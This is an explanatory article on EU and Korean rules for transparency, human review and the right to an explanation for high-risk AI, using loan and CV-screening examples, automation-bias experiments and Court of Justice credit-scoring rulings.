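# Transparency and human review rules for high-risk AI, and whether they reduce the black-box problem

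## The black-box problem and the points where law puts a human

The black-box problem in artificial intelligence is that the people who use a system, check it or are affected by it often cannot tell how it reached its output. For example, a bank's software may give a loan applicant a low score, or a benefits agency's software may flag a claim as possible fraud, and neither the employee using the software nor the person being assessed can tell why.

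Lawmakers in the European Union and in parts of the United States have responded with two kinds of rule. Transparency rules require companies and public bodies to provide information about a system, or to give reasons for a decision that drew on it. Human review rules require them to have a person check the system's output, and that person must be able to decide differently. Both usually apply to high-risk AI systems, meaning systems that a law regulates strictly because their use can seriously affect health, safety or rights.

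The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses terms that are also useful outside Europe. The provider is the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the one that uses it to make or support decisions. The affected person is whoever the decision is about, and the reviewer is the person whose job is to check the output. An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the system's recommendation.

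Most of the evidence so far on whether these rules work comes from older laws, experiments, and systems that agencies and companies were already running, rather than from the AI Act. The Act's requirements for credit scoring and similar uses apply only from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than lawmakers first planned, according to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

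### Three sources of opacity

In a 2016 paper, Jenna Burrell separates three reasons why people cannot understand how an algorithm works: its owner keeps it secret, they lack the technical knowledge to read it, or the model is too complex for anyone to follow. The distinction matters for law because a duty to disclose does not affect all three equally.

A disclosure rule works most directly on secrecy, because someone already has the information and the rule orders them to release it. Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, a review of the legal and technical literature, describes a recurring conflict between people who want to understand and contest decisions and companies that want to protect their trade secrets and their lead over competitors. How much a rule reduces secrecy therefore depends a good deal on its exceptions.

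Lack of technical knowledge is harder to fix through disclosure alone. Publishing source code does not help a loan officer who cannot read it. A rule can help if it specifies both what must be disclosed and who must be able to understand it, for instance by requiring instructions that a bank's staff can follow. Some legal scholars favour a layered approach, in which the public gets plain information while regulators and outside experts get deeper access. This works only if the regulators can understand what they receive, and several scholars Nannini cites warn that some regulators may lack the expertise.

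Complexity remains a problem even when nothing is secret and everyone examining the model is an expert. A machine-learning model derives rules from past data, and those rules may combine hundreds of inputs in ways that don't match human reasoning. One of Burrell's examples was a network that reads handwritten digits. Its internal workings need not correspond to the loops and strokes people use to tell an 8 from a 3. Disclosing every number in such a model would end the secrecy but would not make its rules easier to understand.

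A law can also deal with complexity by accepting an approximate explanation of the output, or by keeping models that nobody can explain out of the decision. According to Nannini, Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles take the stricter position on EU data protection law, suggesting that a company that cannot meet the duty to explain a system cannot lawfully use it.

### One loan application, three points of transparency

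Law can require transparency when the provider hands a system to the deployer, when the system presents its output to the reviewer, and when the deployer informs the affected person. A single loan application involves all three.

Suppose a woman who moved to the country two years ago, and so has a short credit history, asks a bank for a loan to buy a used car. The bank, as deployer, uses scoring software from an outside company, the provider. Before she applies, the company has to give the bank instructions for use. Under *Article 13* in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, these cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that may affect that accuracy and, where applicable, information that helps the bank interpret the output. The instructions might warn that scores are less reliable for people with short credit histories. That warning is useful only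 if the bank's purchasing department passes it on to the person who will read her score.

The reviewer in this case is a loan officer. The software returns a low score and a short list of the factors that counted most. Under *Article 14* in the Commission's edition, the provider must design the system so that the officer can interpret the score, know the system's limits and set the score aside. Under *Article 26*, the bank must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The underlying idea is meaningful human involvement, meaning review by someone with the information, authority and time to change the outcome, rather than a formal sign-off. An officer who has read the warning asks for rent receipts when "short credit history" tops the list, but one who has not read it, or who has forty files to clear by the evening, refuses the loan.

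If the bank refuses, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), on consumer credit, requires it to tell her without delay. The bank must also tell her that the assessment rested on automated processing, that she has a right to human assessment, and how to contest the decision. She can ask for a clear explanation, give her own point of view and request a review. EU member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026, according to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow (2023). The directive excludes mortgages but covers ordinary car loans. *Article 86* of the AI Act provides a more general right to an explanation, but only where other EU law does not already provide one.

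The explanation the applicant received mentioned a credit card debt, but she had paid it off in the spring and closed the card. The software company knew its model's weaknesses and the officer could read the file, but only the applicant could see that the file was wrong. If she had a right to an explanation but not to a review, she would have learned about the mistake, but it would have remained uncorrected.

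### Kinds of explanation

The officer's list of factors is probably a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the system has given its output. Two types come up repeatedly in law and in experiments.

A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to the output. The list on the officer's screen is an example, with short credit history counting most, then the card debt, then income. A counterfactual explanation identifies changes to the inputs that would have changed the decision. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the card debt had been zero. Both describe how the model behaves, but they cannot establish that the debt was real or that a short credit history is a good reason to refuse someone.

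The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough that people can see the reasons for its decisions in the model itself. The standard example is a scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy, if any, a lender loses by choosing an interpretable model. Drawing on earlier work on the AI Act, Nannini reports that post-hoc explanations can be unstable, that there is no standard way to evaluate them, and that they may make people more inclined to accept whatever the system suggests.

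### Automation bias, reliance and trust

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Some of the classic research on it comes from aviation.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker or a gauge went into the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

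The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. Six other times, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Yet the aid also helped students overall. Those who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. People can perform better with a system than without it and still be poor at catching its mistakes, which is their job under human review rules.

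These results apply only partly to a bank or a benefits office. The students had to operate a joystick and react to a gauge within ten seconds, while a loan officer may have several minutes. But the students also had instruments on the same screen that they knew to be accurate, and a loan officer seldom has anything similar to check a score against.

A second experiment in the same report tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Errors did not fall significantly when students were told they must verify all information from the aid, when the word "Verify" was added to each message, or when they worked with a second crew member. Students taught beforehand about automation bias and the mistakes it causes followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but the teaching made no difference to how many unannounced events they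 missed. The AI Act relies on similar remedies. Providers must enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, and for some biometric identification systems the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Skitka's evidence suggests that awareness is more promising than a second person, but only for reducing how often people follow wrong instructions.

Professional experience does not remove the problem. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of modern computerised aircraft fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable as part of the experiment did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who reported feeling accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this comparison was made afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. The pilots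 also tended to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that had not appeared, which is a problem for any rule that relies on reviewers' own accounts of what they considered.

The NASA experiment also illustrates the difference between trust, reliance and trustworthiness, which people often confuse. Trust is an attitude towards a system, reliance is whether people act on its output, and trustworthiness is whether the system is in fact accurate and fit for its purpose. Skitka's students estimated that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They trusted the aid less than it deserved, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Students who thought the aid erred more often tended to follow fewer of its errors, but a questionnaire about trust would still have been a poor guide to their behaviour.

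The aim of human review is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. An officer who overrides more scores may be reversing right ones along with wrong ones, so a researcher has to know which scores were wrong before concluding that review has improved.

### Four tests for a rule

A transparency or human review rule can succeed or fail on four separate tests:

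- Does the person who uses the system, checks it or receives the decision understand it better?
- Do reviewers catch more of its errors?
- Can affected people contest decisions?
- If trust rises, is the increase deserved?

A rule can pass one of these tests and fail another. The students who looked at their gauges could catch the aid's mistakes without knowing how the aid worked, so catching more errors does not require better understanding. A reviewer can also understand the system's output and still miss an error. The loan officer may understand that the card debt lowered the score and still confirm the refusal, because the explanation describes the model correctly and the mistake is in the bank's records.

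Contesting a decision takes more than an explanation. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people cannot challenge a decision if they have no insight into why it went against them. This fairly describes someone who receives a refusal without reasons. But an applicant who has clear reasons will still fail if nobody at the bank has the authority to change the outcome, or if the second reviewer looks only at the same score. Sometimes an applicant needs no insight into the model. If the bank's records wrongly show a closed card as open, a copy of those records and a letter confirming the closure would be enough to correct the mistake.

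A tidy list of factors may increase the officer's and the applicant's trust in a score whether or not the score is accurate. Checking whether that trust is deserved requires measuring how often the final decisions are wrong after human review. A good rule may lower trust. If the provider's instructions show the bank that the scores are unreliable for people who recently arrived in the country, the bank's staff should trust those scores less.

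## The EU AI Act's rules on transparency, oversight and explanation

Four articles of the AI Act govern how information about a high-risk system reaches the people who need it. Article 13 covers what the provider tells the deployer, and Article 14 covers what the reviewer must be able to do. Article 26 covers how the deployer organises the review, and Article 86 covers what the affected person can find out afterwards. CV screening is a useful example because employment is one of the areas in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses.

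Suppose a logistics company receives 900 applications for forty warehouse supervisor jobs. It has bought a tool that scores each CV from 0 to 100 and lists the three factors that affected the score most. Two recruiters use the scores to decide whom to interview. One applicant spent four years out of paid work caring for his father. The tool scores him 41 and lists "employment gap" first, and the company turns him down.

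### What the provider must tell the company

Under Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated edition, the provider must design the tool so that the company can interpret its scores and use them appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that the company can understand. These must cover the tool's purpose and accuracy, foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the measures for human oversight, any changes the provider has planned, and how to keep and read the tool's logs. Good instructions for this tool might warn that it scores people with career breaks less accurately and misreads CVs laid out in two columns.

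Some of the most useful items are qualified. The provider must report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate" and give information for interpreting the output only "where applicable". The provider initially judges whether these conditions hold. It must also describe whatever ability the tool has to explain its output, but this is not quite an obligation to build one. A provider whose tool produced only a score would still have to show that recruiters could interpret it in some other way.

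A list of factors does not solve the problem either, because recruiters may read too much into it. A recruiter who sees "employment gap" at the top may assume that a shorter gap would have raised the score, which may be false for a complex model. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose that providers attach a card to each explanation, stating which conclusions the explanation supports and for which similar cases it holds. They argue that such cards could help providers meet Article 13. Providers would then be responsible for interpreting the explanation, since they can examine the model and recruiters can't.

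Günther and colleagues acknowledge that a card cannot make every explanation understandable. Sometimes it will only reveal that the list of factors doesn't show how the score would change. It is hard to say whether a tool with explanations like that is "sufficiently transparent" under Article 13, because the article sets no minimum.

### What the recruiters must be able to do

Article 14, again in the European Commission's edition, lists five abilities. The provider must supply the tool in a way that gives reviewers these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate". For the two recruiters they would mean roughly the following:

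- Understanding what the tool can and cannot do, and monitoring it for faults. A recruiter might notice that every applicant with a foreign diploma scores below 30.
- Remaining aware of automation bias. After agreeing with fifty scores in a row, she should realise that she may have stopped checking.
- Interpreting the output correctly. A score of 62 could mean a 62% chance that the applicant would do the job well, or a CV that ranks above 62% of the others.
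- Deciding not to use the tool, or disregarding, overriding or reversing its output. She can open the carer's CV and invite him to an interview despite the 41.
- Intervening or stopping the tool. If a software update makes it reject nearly everyone, she can halt it before the company sends the emails.

The provider can build oversight measures into the tool, specify measures for the company to carry out, or do both. For example, it could hide each score until the recruiter has read the CV, or instruct the company to have someone reread a random sample of rejected applications. Hiding the scores works whatever the company does, but the rereading depends on the company setting aside staff for it.

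Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people, usually at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Two people must separately verify and confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and these are the fields where one would most expect to find such systems.

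The word "separately" is important. In Skitka's flight simulations, a second crew member did not significantly reduce errors, but the two students worked together. Two officers who each examine a match without knowing the other's answer might do better. The Act does not require any second check for a CV score.

### What the company must do

Most of the company's own duties are in Article 26. According to the European Commission's text, the company must choose suitable reviewers, give them the necessary support and follow the provider's instructions. If it controls the data going into the tool, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the tool. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

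The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, relaxed the duty on AI literacy. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, companies formerly had to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff who work with AI. They now have to take measures to support its development, and need not guarantee any particular level. This duty is separate from the requirement that reviewers of high-risk systems be competent and trained.

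Article 26 sets no minimum time per case. If the recruiters split the 900 applications and each has one eight-hour day, they can spend 64 seconds on each application. The "necessary support" the company owes them could well include time, but the article doesn't mention time and leaves the company free to organise its own resources. A recruiter can therefore have the authority to override a score but very little time to judge whether she should.

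The company must also tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. The notice need not contain the score or the factors behind it. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before they use a high-risk system at the workplace.

The company must also keep the automatically generated logs that it controls for a period suited to the tool's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If an applicant complains after nine months, the company may already have deleted the record of what the tool did with his CV.

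### What the rejected applicant can find out

Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation from the company rather than from the provider. The right applies if the company based a decision about him on the tool's output, the decision has legal effects or affects him in a similarly significant way, and he considers that it harmed his health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers almost all the uses in Annex III, although EU or national law can create exceptions.

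The explanation has to be clear and meaningful, and it has to cover the role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. In this case the company might tell the applicant that the tool scored every CV, that the recruiters opened only those above 50, and that his score of 41 was due mostly to the gap in his employment. The most useful thing he learns is that nobody opened his CV, because he can understand that without knowing anything about the model and it gives him something specific to complain about.

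Lawmakers added Article 86 late in the drafting process, according to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), a paper on credit scoring. The paper argues that automatic methods of generating explanations are inadequate for such decisions and that "explanation" should be interpreted broadly. A broad interpretation might require the company to tell the carer why a gap in employment should count against a warehouse supervisor at all, while a narrower one would only require it to tell him that the gap lowered his score.

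Neither interpretation entitles him to a new decision. Article 86 includes no right to a second review or to correct a mistake, and it sets no deadline for the company's answer. EU data protection law provides some of these protections for certain automated decisions.

The company can also explain only what it knows. If the provider's instructions do not say how the tool treats career breaks, the recruiters cannot tell the applicant. His right to an explanation therefore depends partly on what the provider chose to include in those instructions under Article 13.

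### Whether the duties concern design or results

Much of Article 14 concerns how the provider builds and supplies a system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and must enable reviewers to understand and override it. On a strict reading, a tool could satisfy the article with clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and an override button, even if the recruiters never used the button and every wrong score led to a wrong decision.

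There are good replies to this objection. Under Article 14, oversight must also aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and people must be able to oversee the system "effectively". An authority could reasonably conclude that an override button hidden behind three menus fails that standard. The provider also doesn't decide how many recruiters the logistics company employs or how long they have for each CV, so it would be odd to hold the provider responsible for either. Article 26 assigns those choices to the company.

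Article 26 requires the company to assign suitable people to oversee the tool and to monitor how it works. The company doesn't have to show that its recruiters catch wrong scores, or that the final list of interviews is better than the one the tool would have produced alone. The provider is responsible for making effective review possible, and the company for the people who carry it out, so neither has a clear duty to find out whether the review works.

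The evidence has the same gap, because the accuracy figures that Article 13 requires describe the tool, while the applicant's result depends on the tool and the recruiter together. The provider may have tested its interface on people who had ten minutes for each CV. The company knows that its own recruiters have about a minute, but it has no test results for those conditions and may be unable to produce them. The company must report risks and serious incidents to the provider, but recruiters will not report wrong scores that they approve without noticing.

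A provider could close part of this gap through its instructions. As an oversight measure, it could require every company using the tool to regularly add some CVs with known scoring errors to the queue and count how many the recruiters catch. Companies would have to comply, because Article 26 obliges them to follow the instructions. But the articles don't require a provider to write such an instruction, and a commercial provider may hesitate to give its customers extra work.

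The vague wording is easier to defend for judgements of merit than for plain mistakes. In CV screening, two good recruiters may disagree about whom to interview, so lawmakers could hardly have set a maximum error rate for such judgements. But when a tool reads a 2019 diploma as a 2009 one, the researcher or inspector knows the correct answer.

The Commission's own evaluation of the Act may not fill the gap. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the Commission must report on possible changes by 2 August 2028. Its report must specifically address the authorities' resources, penalties, technical standards and the number of companies entering the market. That list does not include how often reviewers catch errors, and the duties for CV screening will have applied for only eight months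 by then.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The main high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. They were delayed partly because technical standards were late, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The amendments were also meant to address the problem of missing national authorities.

Under Article 113, the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, with some exceptions. The most important exception covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems and set out the requirements for them and the duties of providers and deployers. These sections include Articles 13, 14 and 26.

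| Rule | Starting date |
|---|---|
| Articles 13, 14 and 26, for uses in Annex III such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26, for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 on the wording of Article 113, but this is open to dispute |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |
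| Other older high-risk systems | Only after a significant change in design |

The last two rows come from Article 111(2) and could matter as much as the delay. A system counts as older if it was on the market or in service before the high-risk duties began. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *Digital Omnibus AI* that this cut-off moved with the new deadlines. So if the logistics company's tool reaches the market in November 2027 and its design doesn't change significantly, the company could keep using it for years outside the high-risk rules. A city council using a tool intended for public authorities would have to comply by August 2030 at the latest.

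This gives providers a reason to release products before the cut-off. Evidence about the Act's effects will also arrive slowly, because many systems in use in 2028 may not be subject to it.

### Whether Article 86 already applies

After the Omnibus, the right to an explanation in Article 86 appears to apply sixteen months before companies have to provide trained reviewers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, under remedies, rather than in Chapter III, and it is not among the exceptions listed in Article 113. Under the text as written, applicants have therefore had this right since 2 August 2026.

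There is a reasonable case for reading the text literally and treating Article 86 as not deferred. Lawmakers made exceptions for individual articles elsewhere in Article 113, so they could have deferred Article 86 too. The right also refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and anyone can check whether recruitment is on that list. An unofficial online edition of the Act gives Article 86 the August 2026 date and Articles 14 and 26 the new dates, but this is weak support because an editor may have updated only some pages.

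*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the opposing view, that in practice Article 86 follows the high-risk timetable to 2 December 2027. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems. Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk, and the Omnibus deferred all of Article 6 except the paragraph on the Commission's guidelines. Until December 2027, then, there may be no system that legally counts as high-risk, and so none to which the right to an explanation applies. Annex III alone cannot settle which systems are high-risk, because Article 6 also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk.

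Article 111(2) strengthens that conclusion, at least on its wording. The whole regulation applies to "operators" of older high-risk systems only if the design changes significantly after the cut-off, and the Act defines operators to include deployers. Every CV-screening tool on the market in December 2026 counts as older. An applicant rejected by a private company today could therefore have no claim under Article 86, and might not gain one in 2027 unless the provider redesigned the tool. A defender of the earlier date could answer that lawmakers wrote this rule to spare companies from rebuilding existing products, and that explaining a decision requires no rebuilding.

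Companies also do not yet have the instructions that Article 13 will give them, which makes an early right to an explanation harder to honour. This affects how detailed an explanation can be more than whether a company can give one. The logistics company, for example, does not need the instructions to tell an applicant that its recruiters opened only CVs with scores above 50.

The later date seems more likely to prevail, mainly because the right depends on a classification that has not started to apply. A rejected applicant can still ask for an explanation, but until a court rules on this, it would be safer to rely on data protection law as well.

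### How authorities could test compliance

Technical standards usually supply the detail that EU product law leaves open. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU has cited one in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the matching legal requirement. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on how providers manage quality, appeared in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

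DIN, the German standards institute, published an English draft on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The draft distinguishes three kinds of measure: reviewing decisions afterwards, stepping in when the system raises an alert, and monitoring it continuously. It also has clauses on how quickly a reviewer must react, overload, training material, and the separate functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output.

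It also has a clause on testing for automation bias, which goes beyond the awareness that Article 14 calls for. But it covers automation bias in less than a page, while its rules for remote biometric identification, including how to keep reviewers independent of each other, take about two. A company that screens CVs will therefore find much less guidance than one that matches faces. A separate draft covers transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry describes that draft as not specific to any sector, so it may not specify how readable a CV score has to be.

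Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), published a guideline with practical recommendations on human oversight before the standards were ready. It revised the guideline in December 2025 and promised to update it again once lawmakers had approved the Omnibus. The guideline refers to an earlier draft standard that combined logging, transparency and human oversight. The standards bodies have since moved transparency and oversight into separate documents, so companies that planned around the combined draft may have to recheck their work.

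The Commission's guidelines are unfinished too. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. The final version is due by early August 2027, four months before the duties begin for recruitment tools. Guidance on matters such as risk management, quality management and monitoring after sale is due in August and September 2027. None of these deadlines is for guidance specifically on Article 14 or Article 86.

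Even with finished standards, an authority would have to decide what counts as proof of compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes options from simple checklists to resource-intensive studies of whether oversight is effective. A checklist for the CV tool might ask whether it has an override function, whether the instructions mention automation bias and whether the recruiters have completed their training. An inspector could complete it in an afternoon and apply it in the same way to every provider, but the company in the example could pass even if no recruiter had ever caught an error.

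Measuring performance would take longer. An inspector could give the recruiters 200 CVs, 20 of which have scores the inspector knows to be wrong, and count both the wrong scores they catch and the right ones they reverse. Suppose a recruiter overrides 30 scores, of which 8 were wrong and 22 were right. She has missed 12 errors and added 22, so the company ends up with 34 wrong outcomes, compared with 20 if it had used the tool alone. The inspector couldn't learn this from a checklist or from the company's override statistics, in which her 30 overrides would look like vigilance.

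People may be more careful during such tests if they know an inspector is watching, and results from one office may not hold in another where recruiters have less time. The tests would also be harder for small providers to afford. It might make sense for providers to run a full study before selling a tool and for deployers to make cheaper spot checks afterwards. Checklists could cover simple matters, such as whether an override function exists.

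Authorities need staff to enforce these rules. Several member states had not appointed the bodies that would supervise certain AI systems when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote its account of the Omnibus, although the deadline had passed in August 2025.

### Recruitment tools built on language models

A recruitment tool built on a language model may produce a fluent paragraph about why an applicant is unsuitable, instead of listing three factors. The model generates this paragraph as it does any other text, so the paragraph does not necessarily describe how the score came about. The provider would have to explain in its instructions how much weight the recruiter should give it, because she might otherwise take it for an account of the model's reasoning.

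Updates are another difficulty, because the firm that sells the screening tool may depend on another company's language model, which that company can change at any time. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe changes that the provider planned at the outset. An unplanned change can count as a "substantial modification" if it affects the tool's compliance or its intended purpose. Without repeating the original tests, it will often be hard to judge whether a new version of the underlying model has either effect.

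The recruiters might also skip the specialist tool and paste CVs into a general chatbot. The chatbot's maker may never have intended it for hiring, so there may be no instructions on scoring applicants. Article 25 of the Act treats a company as the provider if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The logistics company could then owe all of a provider's duties, including tests and instructions, for a model it cannot examine. If the same corporate group makes both the language model and the tool, the Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive competence to supervise the tool.

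### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, well before the EU's high-risk duties. It regulates "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring and loan screening. Companies offering such systems must provide for human oversight and have a plan for explaining the result, the main criteria behind it and, in outline, the training data. They have to explain these only as far as is technically feasible, which could favour the least explainable models. Article 86 of the EU's Act has no such limit. The Korean statute doesn't list the abilities reviewers need, as Article 14 does, or set a standard for how many errors they should catch. The government announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

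## The right to an explanation when credit is refused

Today, the clearest claim to an explanation for someone refused credit by an EU lender is under data protection law. The case that did most to define that claim arose from a phone contract costing ten euros a month.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer known as CK after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that anything beyond what it had already told her was a trade secret.

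The agency had given her little more than a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled in her favour because she could not tell from this how the agency had arrived at the score. The information she received also showed a very good credit standing, although the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay ten euros a month.

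CK had won, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had met its duty to explain, even though the agency had told her nothing new since. She sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert's list included her personal data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whether EU law entitled her to that much information.

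### Two articles and an old dispute

CK's claim rested on two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Companies may still make such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented, but they must then offer safeguards, including human intervention and a chance to contest the decision.

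Article 15(1)(h) covers information. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

Neither article mentions an explanation. The word appears in recital 71, part of the introductory text, which helps courts interpret the regulation but creates no rights by itself. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it contained no such right. They argued that lawmakers had left explanation out of the binding text, and that Article 15 used the same wording as the articles on notices that companies give when they collect data, before any decision exists. On that reading, a lender could comply by telling every applicant that it considers income, debts and past addresses.

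Selbst and Powles disagreed, arguing that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. A general notice about past addresses does not do this, because an applicant cannot learn from it that the agency still lists her at a flat she left years ago.

### When a score is itself the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union paused CK's case while it considered another case about who makes the decision when a lender relies on an outside score. It answered that question in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved.

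A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, rather than SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to.

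If the judges had accepted this, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. The agency could have refused because it made no decision, and the lender generally could not explain a calculation it had never seen. The judges therefore interpreted "decision" broadly, so that a score is itself an automated decision if it plays a determining role in whether a bank grants credit. The German court had found that banks refused applicants with low scores in almost all cases.

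The judges also treated Article 22 as a ban that applies even if nobody objects. An agency whose scores play a determining role therefore needs one of the exceptions, such as authorisation by national law. National Law Review reports that the Court left the administrative court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

The weak point is the word "determining". Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, points out that OQ's score became a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave. A score plainly determines the outcome if a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, but if the bank asks them all for payslips and then refuses 60, the agency can argue that the bank's staff decide. The judgment sets no percentage, and an applicant sees only her own refusal, so she cannot tell which kind of bank refused her.

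Agencies and banks therefore have a reason to add a human step. Applicants may gain if an employee really reconsiders their finances. If the employee only signs off on the score, courts may still treat the decision as automated, but the applicant will have to prove what happened inside the bank.

### What the agency owed CK

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that Article 15(1)(h) gives people like CK "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. This largely ended the old dispute, at least for decisions under Article 22.

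The judges based their reasoning partly on a comparison of translations. The Dutch and Portuguese versions call for useful information, the Romanian for relevant information, and the English and German words can mean both intelligible and valuable. The judges decided that these meanings complement each other. They also reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

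The agency has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data. This matters because she was refused despite her good score. If the agency used a different profile for the phone operator, it has to give her access to that profile and explain why the two results differed.

The explanation also has to be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, but the agency must still give an explanation when the calculation is complex. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. The agency might say, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and the computer scientist Chris Russell had proposed this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, for the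 GDPR in 2017, partly because a company can give one without revealing its model.

A short explanation is easier to read than the expert's list but harder to check. CK could have paid someone to recalculate her score if she had the formula and other people's scores, but with only a plain paragraph she has to take the agency's word. This agency had already sent her a score that did not fit its verdict. The Vienna court had worried that a company could give false information unnoticed, which would leave the right to information worth little.

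The ruling on trade secrets partly addresses that worry. An agency that considers information secret must now give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access wherever it would expose a trade secret, and the judges held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. An official who sees the formula could compare it with the explanation the applicant received, but the judgment only requires officials to balance interests and does not expressly require that comparison.

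CK's right to check her own data comes from the opening words of Article 15(1) and is separate from her right to an explanation. The right to check data is the one the car-loan applicant with the paid-off credit card would need most.

### A wider right for borrowers

Both rulings concern decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 18(8) of the EU's consumer credit directive does not require this. It applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. An applicant therefore has the same rights whether the bank relies on an automated score alone or also reads her payslips. In slides for the consumer organisation BEUC, Muller describes this as broader in scope than the GDPR.

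The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and how it affected the decision. The applicant can also request a review of both the assessment and the decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues that this provision, not Article 86 of the AI Act, governs explanations of credit scores. It gives the example of a model that would have approved an applicant if he had been 50 or younger. He cannot act on that information to get credit, but it could help him argue in court that the model discriminates by age.

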